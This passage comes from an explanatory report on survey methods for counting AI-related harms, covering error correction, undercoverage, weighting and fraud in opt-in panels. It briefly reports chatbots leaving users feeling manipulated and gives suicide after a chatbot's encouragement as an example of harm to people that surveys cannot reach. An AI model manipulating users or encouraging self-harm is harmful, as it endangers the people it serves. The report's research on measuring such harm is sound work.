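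The standard interval is also slightly misleading at such low numbers because it treats asymmetrical uncertainty as symmetrical. An exact calculation for 20 cases gives a range of about 61,000 to 154,000. If the survey found no victims, the standard formula would give an interval of zero width, as if the harm were certain not to exist. A better rule is that zero cases among n people are compatible with a prevalence of up to about 3/n. In the example, up to 15,000 people could have suffered the harm without any of them appearing in the sample.

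These intervals don't account for people who refuse to take part. In 1971, about 97% of households in the general survey around San Jose agreed to an interview, compared with 60% in the national survey in 2024 and 53% in 2025. Weighting can correct for different response rates between groups, such as young men and retired women, but not for victims being less willing to answer than other people of the same age and sex.

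Wrong answers are also a problem when a harm is rare. In the example, 9,980 of the 10,000 respondents are not victims. If one in a thousand of them says yes by mistake, perhaps because they misunderstood the question or were thinking of something from three years ago, the survey gains about ten false victims. The count rises from 20 to 30, and the estimate becomes 150,000. Missed victims matter much less, because if one in ten real victims says no, the count falls by only two. In the American survey, respondents who say yes must then describe what happened in an incident report. Analysts can remove some false positives by leaving out events that don't fit, but they can't do this with a poll that asks only one yes-or-no question.

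## Asking people whether AI has harmed them

Asking people about AI harms is harder than asking about burglary, because nearly everyone knows what a burglary is and whether they have had one. People may know that they lost money without knowing that software imitated the caller's voice, or they may see fake videos every week without being harmed by any of them. Published survey results on AI harm range from under 1% to 67%, and much of the spread comes from researchers asking different questions.

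### The Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing survey

The highest of these figures comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?*, a survey it ran with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI and data science. The sample was good by the standards of opinion research. The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) surveyed its own panel between 25 October and 24 November 2024. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* explains that panel members come from random-sample studies such as the British Social Attitudes survey, whereas many online panels consist of volunteers. NatCen invited 5,650 members and 3,513 UK residents took part, a response rate of 62%. Interviewers telephoned the 222 who did not use the internet or preferred to talk, and the rest answered online.

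The researchers asked about four kinds of online harm "that may have been AI-generated". False information was the most common, at 61%, followed by financial fraud or scams (58%), deepfake images or videos (58%) and content promoting violence, abuse or hate (39%). 67% reported at least one of the four a few times, and 39% reported at least one many times. For each harm, at least 20% of people were unsure whether AI had generated what they saw.

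These figures measure encounters, so someone who spotted a fake video of a politician and laughed at it could truthfully give the same answer as someone who lost their savings to one. The crime survey for England and Wales estimated 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025, fewer than one for every ten adults. The 58% figure for fraud has no stated time limit, so it ought to be higher than the survey's annual rate, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many people said yes because they had received a scam message, whether or not they fell for it.

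A yes also doesn't establish that AI was involved, because the question covered harms that only might have involved it. That qualification is easily lost. One of the report's own headings refers to exposure to "AI-generated harms", and ITI's *What does the public really think about AI?* (2025), an article for translators and interpreters, says that two-thirds of respondents had experienced such harms. The 67% is not an upper limit on AI harm either, because the list contains only things that people see online, so a patient failed by a diagnostic system or a tenant turned down by a screening system could not report it.

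Young people reported the most encounters. Among those aged 18 to 24, 85% had come across deepfakes and 81% false information. Men reported more encounters than women for every harm, and the institutes suggest that some women avoid trouble by posting less and limiting contact with others online. Men may also be quicker to decide something is fake. The survey cannot separate these explanations because it measured what people noticed, not what they were shown.

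Few of the same respondents had heard of AI that makes decisions about people. While 93% had heard of driverless cars and 61% of large language models such as ChatGPT, only 24% had heard of AI that assesses whether someone will repay a loan, and 18% of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. The institutes asked about personal experience of chatbots but not of loan and welfare systems, because they thought people would probably find it hard to say whether they had dealt with one. That was sensible, but it means even a well-sampled survey cannot measure people's experience of decisions they do not know were automated.

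### Seeing a deepfake and being in one

Questions about who a deepfake showed give much lower figures. In a June 2024 poll described in *Deepfakes demean defraud disinform*, the UK communications regulator Ofcom asked people whether they had seen a deepfake and, if so, what it showed. Of the adults who had seen one, 14% had seen a sexual deepfake. Of those, 64% said it showed a celebrity or public figure, 15% someone they knew, and 6% themselves. So about 0.8% of adults who had seen any deepfake had seen a sexual one of themselves.

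Even that figure is a flawed measure of victims, because it omits people who appear in a fake image but have never seen it. It also rests on very few respondents, so a handful of careless answers could change it greatly. The 15% who recognised someone they knew can't be used to count victims either. If a fake picture of one pupil goes round a class of thirty, thirty people can report it, and adding up their answers would count one victim thirty times.

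Another UK survey, *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy et al., 2024), found a similar contrast between concern and experience. In it, 50.2% of respondents had seen deepfakes of celebrities and 34.1% had seen deepfakes of politicians. Relatively few had been exposed to harmful deepfakes, but 90.4% were very or somewhat concerned about the spread of deepfakes. Asking people how worried they are therefore tells us almost nothing about the prevalence of harm.

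### Sexual images of children and teenagers

Researchers have the most direct evidence about children, though records of harm to them are especially poor. Raza (2026) notes in *The Deepfakes We Missed* that the fake images in a 2024 case involving more than 500 South Korean schools spread mainly through encrypted messaging, where outsiders could not count them.

Disrupting Harm, a project of UNICEF, the campaign network ECPAT International and the police organisation INTERPOL, ran the largest surveys. Its second phase surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country, along with about 1,000 parents or carers. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) gave the first results in February. In 11 countries, at least 1.2 million children said that someone had turned pictures of them into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some countries the rate was 1 in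 25. A later report, UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), puts the number at over 1.1 million children in one year across nine countries. The two reports cover different sets of countries, so the smaller number is not evidence of a fall.

The researchers reached these totals by multiplying each country's rate by its number of children and the share of them who use the internet. Countries with large populations, such as Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan, therefore affect the totals most, although each contributed only about as many interviews as Montenegro. In a sample of 1,000, a rate of 1 in 25 is based on about 40 children, and a rate of 1% on only about ten. For a measured rate of 1 in 25, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.8% to 5.2% from sampling error alone, and the clustering of interviews by area would widen that range.

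Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026) asked more detailed questions in an Australian study, *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*, which surveyed 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 in March and April 2026. They first asked whether anyone had ever used the internet or a phone to share sexual images of the respondent without consent, and whether an adult had ever used either to ask the respondent to talk about sex or send sexual images. They then asked only those who said yes, "Did any of these incidents involve the use of any AI?", and gave examples such as altering an image or changing a voice.

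| Experience before age 18 | Share of all respondents | Share of those cases involving AI | AI cases as a share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images shared without consent | 6.4% | 26.0% | 1.7% |
| Sexual request from an adult | 11.3% | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Either | 14.9% | 14.9% | 2.2% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. It is based on few people, since 2.2% of the sample is about 42 respondents. The 95% interval for AI's share of the image-sharing cases runs from about 17% to 35%.

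Cubitt and colleagues counted "don't know" and "prefer not to say" as no AI, which they expect makes their figures too low. They also point out that some uses of AI are easier to recognise than others. A girl who sees a nude picture of herself knows whether she posed for it, but she may be unable to tell that the teenage boy messaging her is a man using altered photographs and a disguised voice. The AI figure for sexual requests may therefore be low partly because some victims did not realise they were being deceived.

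Girls were more likely than boys to have been victims (18.9% against 10.6%). But among victims, 26.6% of boys said AI was involved, compared with 9.0% of girls. That is about 2.8% of all boys surveyed and 1.7% of all girls. Nobody checked the individual cases, so it is unclear whether boys face more abuse that uses AI or suspect AI more readily.

The researchers took their main questions from a national survey that collected data in 2021, so the two sets of results should be comparable. The share reporting a sexual request from an adult was 17.7% in 2021 and 11.3% in 2026. Cubitt and colleagues consider the surveys broadly consistent after accounting for differences in sampling, but the drop of 6.4 percentage points is too large to be chance, and it is nearly three times the whole AI-related figure of 2.2%. The researchers recruited from an online panel, with quotas for age, sex and location,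 and sent 39,196 invitations, about 21 for every completed survey. If changes in who answers can move the total this far, small changes in AI-related abuse between surveys will be hard to detect.

American researchers have used better sampling but collected less detail on AI. In *Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 482 teenagers aged 13 to 17 from a random-sample panel between February and December 2025, asking about the previous four weeks. The teenagers reported separately what happened online and offline, and on which of 20 platforms. Across both settings, 44.3% had witnessed harassment and 29.6% had experienced it directly. Online, 13.5% had received unwanted sexual images and 9.6% had seen content that encouraged self-harm, compared with 2.0% and 5.1% offline.

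The main outcomes did not include AI involvement, so these figures cover online harms in general, of which AI cases would be a subset. A follow-up question on AI would be easy to add, but the sample is too small for the answers to be of much use. A harm that affected 1% of teenagers in a four-week period would appear in about five of the 482.

### People who use chatbots

Surveys of chatbot users mostly ask about AI from the start, because every respondent has used it. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, commissioned one with 4,000 respondents. DRCF's *Understanding Consumer Use of Generative AI* reports that 11% of users who had noticed a problem with a tool's output said such problems had harmed them or someone else. The question's examples of harm were damage to health, financial loss and serious mistakes at work.

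Converting this into a rate for all users takes care, because the report's text puts the share who had noticed no problem at 70%, while its chart puts it at 24%. The harm question went to 1,433 of the 2,037 users, which fits the chart much better. Eleven per cent of 1,433 is about 158 people, or roughly 8% of all users.

The question covered harm "to you or others", so the 8% who reported harm were not necessarily harmed themselves, and two colleagues could both report the same mistake at work. Respondents also used their own definitions of harm. Their examples included scams and false information that caused trouble at work, but also getting caught using AI in a university essay or exam where the rules forbade it. Few researchers would count a student caught cheating as a victim, but they can't exclude such cases when the survey asks only one yes-or-no question.

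Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, asked Americans about feelings instead. Their May 2026 survey of 1,505 adults included 1,163 users of large language models. Of these users, 22% said they had felt manipulated and 39% said they were growing too dependent on the tools for answers. Yet 42% said AI had improved their critical thinking, and only 8% said AI had made it worse. Someone who felt manipulated might have noticed some flattery or followed dangerous advice for months. Without a description of what happened, how long it lasted and what it led to, there is no sensible way to convert the 22% into a number of people harmed.

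Both surveys leave out harm to people who never used the system. Li and colleagues found that these non-users are most of the generative-AI victims in the incident databases. People's answers also don't reliably show whether they are users. In the DRCF survey, 44% of people said they did not use generative AI, but many of them realised they had when shown a list of tools or screenshots of search engines with AI built in.

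### Recall periods and telling others

The surveys ask about very different stretches of time, and only some of them provide a reporting rate.

| Survey | Period covered | Share who told someone or sought help |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | None stated | Not reported |
| UNICEF Innocenti | Past year | Under 60% of cases, for all sexual abuse involving technology |
| Cubitt and colleagues | Childhood, up to 18 | 64% for shared images and 59% for sexual requests, in the 2021 survey |
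| Lee and colleagues | Past four weeks | Not a main outcome |
| DRCF | Ever | About 22% of those who felt they needed redress |
| Rainie and Anderson | None stated | Not reported |

Researchers cannot multiply a four-week rate to get an annual one. A year contains thirteen four-week periods, and thirteen times the 29.6% of American teenagers who experienced harassment in four weeks is 385%. Many of the same teenagers must be victims month after month, and only a survey that follows them over time could show how many different teenagers experience harassment in a year.

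Questions about a whole childhood can also give an outdated picture of harm from a technology this new. In the Australian survey, the median age at which victims first had an image shared was 14. People aged 16 to 18 in 2026 turned 14 between about 2021 and 2024, when image generators were less capable and harder to use. AI's share of such abuse today may therefore be higher than the 26% who mentioned it. A question about the past year would be more current but would find fewer cases.

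Official records contain so little because children rarely report abuse to official services, according to UNICEF Innocenti's figures. Children told nobody in more than four in ten cases. When they did tell someone, they most often told a friend (23%). Helplines, social workers and the police together heard about fewer than 1% of cases. Children most often said they kept quiet because they did not know whom to turn to. These rates cover 21 countries and all sexual abuse involving technology. If they also hold for AI-made images, fewer than about 11,000 of the 1.1 million children in nine countries told any of those services. The three incident databases that Jiao and colleagues searched contained 1,331 incidents involving minors, across all types of AI harm. One incident can cover many children, but the gap between 1,331 incidents and 1.1 million children is still very large.

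The DRCF's figure is for redress, such as compensation, an apology or a change to the tool, which 6% of respondents had sought. Of the other 94%, 12% had needed redress but did not know how to get it, and 10% had needed it but thought it impossible to get. In total, nearly 27% of respondents had sought or needed redress, and fewer than one in four of them had sought it.

### Describing the event before mentioning AI

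The Australian researchers had good reason to ask about the event first. Someone who received a call from a stranger imitating their son can report the call and what they lost without having an opinion on how the caller did it. If the question is "Has AI been used to defraud you?", anyone who blames an ordinary impostor says no and isn't counted. The number of people who say yes would then rise whenever news coverage led more people to suspect AI, just as the number of records can. With a separate question about the event, researchers can see whether fraud has increased or only the share that victims attribute to AI.

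Mentioning AI early may also affect the answers. In the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing survey, respondents read a definition of AI and then considered uses such as policing, cancer diagnosis and driverless cars. People who have just spent ten minutes thinking about AI may be more likely to attribute a suspicious message to it. Researchers could measure this effect by randomly splitting a sample in half and asking each half the questions in a different order. The Bureau of Justice Statistics used a similar split to compare its old and new questionnaires.

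Plain wording also helps. An expert group convened by the ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, agreed that survey designers should know the formal definition of AI but keep overly technical terms out of the questions. Questions about a fake sexual image might read as follows.

| Purpose | Possible question | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Event | In the past 12 months, has anyone made or shared a sexual picture or video that looked like you, without your agreement? | Prevalence, whatever the technology |
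| Effects | Because of this, did you miss school or work, lose money, or need medical help or counselling? | How badly it hurt people |
| AI | Do you think someone used an app or computer program to make or change it? What makes you think so? | Attribution, and the grounds for it |
| Disclosure | Whom, if anyone, did you tell? | Reporting rate |

The question about effects matters more for some harms than others. Making a sexual image of someone without consent violates their rights even if they never miss school because of it, so everyone who truthfully says yes to the first question is a victim. For fraud, a useful survey has to distinguish people who received a message, people who replied and people who lost money. The 58% figure is hard to interpret because it combines these groups.

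Asking people why they suspect AI helps analysts judge how reliable their answers are. "I never posed for that picture" is strong evidence that somebody fabricated or altered it, while "The email was too well written" is only weak evidence that AI wrote it. A "don't know" option is also essential, and researchers should publish how many people chose it. Suppose that out of 100 victims, 26 say AI was involved, 54 say it was not and 20 do not know. The share of cases involving AI is 26% if the uncertain cases count as no and 46% if they count as yes, and publishing both figures is more informative than choosing one.

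That range still assumes that the people who gave a definite answer were right, and many will have been wrong. In Public First's *Is the internet starting to feel less human?*, 68% of people said they had taken AI content for real or human and only later found out. The poll's sponsor, Tools for Humanity, has an interest in the result because it develops ways to prove that an online user is a person (Stanton, 2026, *Nearly two thirds (64%) say digital scams and fraud have increased*). Among people aged 65 and over, 61% said that AI content had never fooled them, compared with 11% of those aged 18 to 24. Older people may come across less of it, but some of them have surely been fooled without finding out.

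### Correcting for wrong answers

Good wording reduces errors but does not remove them. Two figures describe how well a question works. Sensitivity is the share of real victims who say yes. Specificity is the share of everyone else who say no. If P is the true prevalence and A is the apparent prevalence, meaning the share of respondents who say yes, then

A = P × sensitivity + (1 − P) × (1 − specificity)

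The first part is victims who answer correctly, and the second is non-victims who say yes by mistake. Suppose that an AI harm affects 1% of people, and that the question has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. In a survey of 10,000 people, the answers would come out like this on average:

| | Say yes | Say no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
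| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The survey would report a prevalence of 2.8%, almost three times the true rate, and 198 of the 278 people who said yes (71%) would be wrong. This happens even though 98% of non-victims answer correctly, because there are 99 of them for every victim. Interviewing a million people would shrink the margin of error but leave the estimate at 2.8%.

If the two rates are known, rearranging the formula gives the true prevalence. Epidemiologists, who use it for imperfect medical tests, call the result the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

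P = (A + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

P = (0.0278 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0078 / 0.78 = 0.01

This recovers the 1%, but only because the example used the correct rates. A small mistake about specificity changes the answer a great deal:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence, with sensitivity at 80% |
|---|---|
| 98.5% | 1.6% |
| 98.0% | 1.0% |
| 97.5% | 0.4% |
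| 97.0% | Below zero |

A negative prevalence estimate means that the assumed false positives outnumber the people who said yes, so the assumption is wrong or the sample was unusual. Mistakes about sensitivity change the estimate much less. With specificity held at 98%, the estimated prevalence is 1.3% if sensitivity is assumed to be 60% and 0.8% if it is assumed to be 100%. Researchers who can measure only one of the rates for a rare harm should therefore measure specificity.

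The correction also increases the margin of error, because it divides the sampling error by 0.78. With 10,000 respondents, the 95% interval around the corrected 1% runs from about 0.6% to 1.4%. With 1,000 respondents, roughly the size of one country's sample in the UNICEF project, the interval runs from zero to about 2.3%. Uncertainty about the error rates would widen both intervals.

False positives can also make changes over time look smaller. If the true prevalence in the example doubled from 1% to 2%, the share saying yes would rise from 2.8% to 3.6%, an increase of only 28%.

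Nobody has published error rates for the surveys in this section, but plausible values show which results are most sensitive to such errors. If sensitivity was 80% and specificity 98%, UNICEF's rate of 1 in 25 (4%) would fall to 2.6%. If 80% of victims in the Australian survey recognised AI when it was present and 5% wrongly suspected it when it was not, AI's share of the image-sharing cases would rise from 26% to 28%, and its share of the sexual requests would fall from 8.6% to 4.8%. The finding that AI plays a part in a substantial minority of image abuse is therefore fairly robust, but mistaken suspicion could account for most of the figure for sexual requests.

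Asking about the event first also limits the number of false positives. If researchers asked 10,000 people directly whether anyone had used AI to share a sexual image of them, a false positive rate of 2% would add nearly 200 false cases. If they first asked about any shared sexual image, the Australian rate implies that 640 people would say yes, and about 474 of those cases would not involve AI. If 5% of those 474 people then wrongly said that AI was involved, they would add only 24 false cases. Some of the 640 may have misreported the event itself, but far fewer people could give a wrong answer about AI.

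### Where the error rates could come from

Researchers could estimate a survey's sensitivity with a reverse record check like the one in San Jose. Instead of police files, they could use bank or platform records to find and survey people who lost money to a cloned voice or asked for a fake nude to be removed. The share who mentioned the event would be the survey's sensitivity for reported cases. Sensitivity would probably be lower for people who had told nobody. Results in San Jose varied so much between crimes that each type of AI harm would need its own check.

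Specificity is harder to measure because no list exists of people to whom nothing happened. Interviewers can avoid the need for it by going back to everyone who said yes, asking for a full account and, where people are willing, looking at the messages, pictures or bank statements. In the example above, perfect checks would confirm 80 of the 278 cases, and dividing 80 by the sensitivity of 80% gives the correct number of victims, 100. The American survey does part of this through its incident report, but its interviewers do not ask to see evidence.

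A low result also limits how high the false positive rate can be. Among the American teenagers, 2.0% reported receiving unwanted sexual images offline. Even if all of them were mistaken, the false positive rate for that question could not have been much above 2%, apart from sampling error. Researchers could check for false positives deliberately by asking about an event that cannot have happened, such as a scam involving an invented company. Anyone who reports it is guessing, joking or not reading the question. Cubitt and colleagues used attention checks and other tests to remove 16 unreliable respondents, but such tests do not remove people who read the question carefully and misunderstand it.

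Judgements about AI need a separate test, because a victim can describe an event accurately and still be wrong about whether AI was involved. Researchers could play people recordings of real and cloned voices, or show them real and generated pictures, and see how often they identify each correctly. The conditions would have to resemble real life, because someone in a quiet room who knows that half the voices are fake will do better than a parent who answers the phone at night to what sounds like a crying child. Researchers would also need to repeat the test regularly, since cloned voices are becoming more convincing and the public is becoming more suspicious. Better fakes lower the sensitivity of the AI question and greater suspicion lowers its specificity, so error rates measured in one year could give the wrong correction in the next.

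## People whom surveys do not reach

A survey can miss people through undercoverage or nonresponse, however good its questions are. Undercoverage happens when people are missing from the sampling frame, the list or procedure used to choose whom to invite. For example, a man who sleeps in his car has no chance of being invited to a survey that samples addresses. Nonresponse happens when people are invited but do not answer. Reminders and payments can reduce nonresponse but not undercoverage.

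Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, faced both problems in a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. The centre recruits its panel from a Postal Service list of addresses that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, so up to one person in ten has no chance of joining (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Among panel members invited to this survey, 87% took part. But the recruitment surveys had a response rate of only 12%, 74% of the people asked to join the panel agreed, and 40% of those were still active. Multiplying the four rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3%. The 62% response rate in the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing survey is also a share of people who had already joined a panel.

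The people most likely to be missing are often exposed to AI harms of their own.

| Group | Why surveys miss them | An AI harm they could suffer |
|---|---|---|
| People who are offline | Many surveys are online only | A phone scam using a cloned voice |
| Homeless people | They have no address to sample | Wrongful refusal of benefits by an automated system |
| People in prisons and care homes | Household surveys leave out institutions | An inaccurate risk score in a parole decision |
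| Undocumented migrants | They may avoid strangers who ask questions | A false match by facial recognition |
| Young children | Most surveys have a minimum age | A fake sexual image based on a school photograph |
| People who have died | Nobody can interview them | Suicide after encouragement from a chatbot |

The categories can overlap. Many undocumented migrants live at addresses in the sampling frame, so a survey covers them in principle, but they may not answer the door.

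### How much the missing people matter

The bias from undercoverage depends on how many people are missing and how different they are:

bias = share not covered × (prevalence among the covered − prevalence among the uncovered)

Suppose a survey's frame omits 10% of the population. An AI harm has affected 12% of those people and 4% of everyone else. If the survey is otherwise perfect, it reports a prevalence of 4%, and the bias is

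0.10 × (4% − 12%) = −0.8 percentage points

The true prevalence is therefore 4.8%. Out of every 1,000 people, the survey covers 900, including 36 victims, and misses 100, including 12 victims. Its estimate of 4% is only moderately too low, but anyone who used it to learn who the victims are, or what help they need, would learn nothing about a quarter of them.

As with false positives, a bigger sample would not fix this. With 10,000 interviews, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3.6% to 4.4%, which excludes the true figure.

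The same formula applies to nonresponse, with people who did not answer replacing people who were not covered. When only 3% respond, almost all of the difference between respondents and nonrespondents becomes bias. If the prevalence is 4% among respondents and 4.5% among everyone else, the bias is 0.97 × −0.5, so the estimate is about half a percentage point too low. Even a survey with an excellent frame therefore depends on respondents resembling nonrespondents, or on statisticians adjusting for the differences.

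### Random samples and volunteers

Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) distinguishes probability-based panels, which recruit people by randomly sampling addresses or telephone numbers, from opt-in samples, which recruit volunteers through advertisements, reward websites and sign-up pages. In a probability panel, someone without internet access can receive an invitation by post and answer by telephone. Pew interviewed 189 people this way in its February 2026 survey, and the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing survey also offered telephone interviews. Opt-in online panels miss people without internet access, because people have to be online to volunteer.

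Survey volunteers can differ a lot from the general population. In the Oxford study *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 through Prolific, a website whose members sign up to take part in studies. The sample matched the UK population on age, gender and region, but 89% of respondents rated their digital skills as good or very good, 58.9% had a degree, and 92.7% had used a large language model. In a study Ipsos conducted for the BBC, published two months later, 58% had used one. The Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing survey had found 40% in late 2024, although some of that gap must reflect growth in use over the following year.

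Enock and Margetts acknowledge that the overall rates of use in their survey probably don't represent the UK, and present the survey as evidence of how users behave. Treating it as a sample of the whole population would distort an estimate of harm. Suppose chatbots have harmed 8% of their users, roughly the rate in the survey for the four UK regulators. That is 7.4% of all adults if 92.7% of adults are users, but 4.6% if 58% are. For harms that mostly affect people with poor digital skills, the estimate would probably be too low rather than too high. Enock and Margetts also surveyed no one under 18.

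### What weighting can repair

Weighting corrects the mix of respondents when researchers know the true mix. Suppose an AI harm affects 2% of graduates and 6% of other people, and 35% of the population are graduates. A sample that is 59% graduates would give a prevalence of 3.6%. Giving each graduate less weight and everyone else more, until graduates count for 35% of the total, raises the estimate to the true prevalence of 4.6%.

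Weighting works only if the non-graduates in the sample resemble those outside it. If the harm affects 6% of non-graduates who join online panels but 8% of non-graduates in general, the true prevalence is 5.9% and the weighted estimate is still 4.6%. Digital skills pose the same problem. Researchers could give more weight to the roughly 220 people in the Oxford survey who did not rate their skills as good or very good. But all of them were able to find and complete an online survey, so they cannot represent people who have never used a computer. Weighting also cannot correct for a group with no members in the sample.

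Pew Research Center tested weighted samples against 28 benchmarks from official records and large government surveys. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for three probability panels and 5.8 points for three opt-in samples. The opt-in samples overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points and workers' compensation by 9. Even the probability panels, which recruit at random, all overstated voter turnout by 8 or 9 points, probably because voters are more willing to join panels. Gottfried and colleagues report that by 2026 Pew was weighting its panel to match an outside estimate of turnout, along with national figures for volunteering and internet use. AI harm has no such benchmark, so a similar error in a survey of it could go unnoticed.

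Weighting also assumes that people told the truth. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out that methods for combining opt-in samples with better data make the sample more representative but assume the answers are accurate. If a respondent invents an answer, giving that respondent a larger weight makes the error worse.

### False answers in opt-in panels

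Many opt-in respondents invent answers because they earn a small reward for each survey and want to finish quickly. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, asked 11,114 opt-in respondents about four things that virtually nobody has done. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, 9% that they had received money in 2023 from a government agency that closed in 1920, 8% that they had served on a rare type of icebreaker, and 6% that they used an invented social media platform. In total, 18% said yes to at least one.

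False answers like these would outnumber true reports of a rare harm. In the earlier example of a harm that affects 1% of people, lowering the specificity from 98% to 90% would raise the survey's result from 2.8% to 10.7%.

The problem is especially bad among people who say they are young or Hispanic. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes an earlier opt-in survey in which 12% of respondents under 30 said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic. Pew also asked its own probability panel a question from another organisation's opt-in poll, in which 20% of Americans under 30 had agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. In Pew's panel, 3% of that age group agreed. Many people who give false answers may also be lying about their age or ethnicity to qualify for surveys that want members of these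 groups. This is a concern for research on deepfakes and chatbots, which often focuses on young people.

Mercer tried three ways of removing bad respondents. One was to drop anyone who said yes to an impossible claim. Another was to use a commercial screening system that checks answers and technical data before the survey begins. The last was to keep only people whose name and address matched a national voter file.

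| | No screening | Impossible claims | Commercial screening | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | None | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 ordinary questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a nonsensical or otherwise unsuitable written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | Almost unchanged |
| Average effect of listing an answer first, in percentage points | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

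Checking respondents against the voter file made the sample worse, because honest people were often unwilling to give their address and some dishonest ones gave details that matched a real voter. The other two methods helped, but respondents still favoured whichever answer came first, so some careless people must have remained. The Australian survey of 16- to 18-year-olds removed 16 unreliable respondents, under 1% of its sample. Its panel may have been much better than the one Mercer tested, or its checks may have missed unreliable respondents.

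These tests may also be out of date. Mercer's respondents answered in November 2024, when only about 1% of the written answers were obviously AI-written. The survey firm SSRS warns that AI bots can now open many panel accounts and complete hundreds of surveys a day, and current models write prose that is much harder to recognise as AI-written. Recruiting by post is a strong defence, because a fraudster cannot choose to join a random sample of addresses.

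### Extending the sample

Statisticians have several methods for studying groups that ordinary surveys miss or barely reach. As of December 2026, surveys that cover AI harms appear to have used only one of them, oversampling. There seem to be no published estimates of such harms from combined sampling frames, referral chains, list experiments or questions about acquaintances.

Combining two frames is the most direct answer to undercoverage. Researchers might draw one sample from a list of email addresses and another from telephone numbers, and ask everyone whether they could also have been in the other sample. People on both lists have two chances of selection, so counting them normally would give them too much influence. Suppose that each respondent in either sample represents 5,000 people on that list, and that the samples contain these victims:

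| Where victims could be reached | Email sample | Telephone sample | Estimated victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email only | 60 | | 300,000 |
| Both | 20 | 25 | 112,500 |
| Telephone only | | 12 | 60,000 |

One sample gives an estimate of 100,000 people on both lists and the other gives 125,000, for an average of 112,500. Adding the two samples together gives 585,000, and subtracting the overlap leaves a total of 472,500. The method assumes that respondents know which lists they are on and that everyone is on at least one. A list of people who use homeless shelters could supplement a sample of addresses in the same way, but it would still omit people who sleep outdoors and avoid shelters.

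Oversampling helps with groups that are in the sampling frame but too small to study, though it cannot reach people outside the frame. Researchers select members of the group at a higher rate, then give their responses less weight. If a group makes up 4% of the population and 12% of the sample, each member counts for a third as much as they otherwise would. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute did this in their survey, whose respondents included 1,319 people on low incomes, 962 with poor digital skills, 433 Asian people and 198 Black people. These numbers are large enough to compare attitudes or common experiences, but if a harm affects 2% of people, 198 respondents would include about four victims.

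### Sampling through social contacts

Some groups have no usable list of members. In respondent-driven sampling, researchers start with a few members of the group, called seeds, and give each a limited number of invitations to pass on to other members. The recruits receive invitations in turn, and after several waves the sample should depend less on who the seeds were. Brazilian researchers recruited 3,487 heavy drug users in ten cities this way in 2009, according to *Assessing the HIV-1 Epidemic in Brazilian Drug Users*.

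Someone who knows twenty other members is about twice as likely to be invited as someone who knows ten, so analysts give the first person half the weight. This weighting assumes that members know one another, that chains of acquaintance connect the whole group, that people pass on invitations roughly at random, and that they accurately report how many contacts they have. Recruitment often violates these assumptions. *Estimating the Sizes of Populations at High Risk for HIV* notes that better-off drug users in Curitiba, Brazil, were less likely to join such a sample.

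The sample shows what share of the group has had some experience, but not how big the group is. Estimating its size also requires a count, such as how many members have visited a particular clinic. If 500 members have visited it and 10% of the sample say they have, the group has about 5,000 members. In *Using data from respondent-driven sampling studies to estimate the number of people*, Wu, Crawford and colleagues (2017) tried three ways to estimate the number of people who inject drugs in part of Estonia. They caution that the assumptions behind standard methods may not hold for such groups.

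Recruiting victims through other victims would make little sense for most AI harms. Two pensioners who lost money to cloned voices, for example, have no reason to know each other, so neither could refer researchers to the other. The method would suit a connected community that surveys miss, such as undocumented workers in one city, whose members could be asked about AI among other topics.

### List experiments

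Other people receive surveys but are too ashamed to answer truthfully, as many victims of sexual blackmail or romance fraud may be. In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide the sample in half. One half sees four ordinary statements, such as "I moved house last year", and reports how many are true without saying which. The other half also sees a sensitive statement, such as "Someone threatened to share a fake sexual picture of me". Because the division is random, the ordinary statements should be true equally often in both halves, so any difference between the average counts should come from the sensitive statement. If the averages are 1.80 and 1.84, an estimated 4% of people have received such a threat.

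The method assumes that the extra statement does not change how people answer the others, and that they count it honestly. Someone for whom all five statements are true has no privacy, because answering "five" reveals that each one is true.

List experiments protect respondents' privacy but give much less precise estimates. With 4,000 respondents and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 1), the margin of error on the 4% estimate would be about 6 percentage points. A direct question to the same 4,000 people would have a margin of 0.6 points, so a list experiment would need about a hundred times as many respondents to match it. Careless answers can also inflate the estimate. Respondents who pick a number at random will average 2 on the shorter list and 2.5 on the longer one, as if half of them were victims. If 10% of respondents do this, the estimate rises from 4% to 8.6%. List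 experiments are therefore better suited to harms that are both embarrassing and fairly common, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, and they need a sample with few bogus respondents.

### Asking about acquaintances

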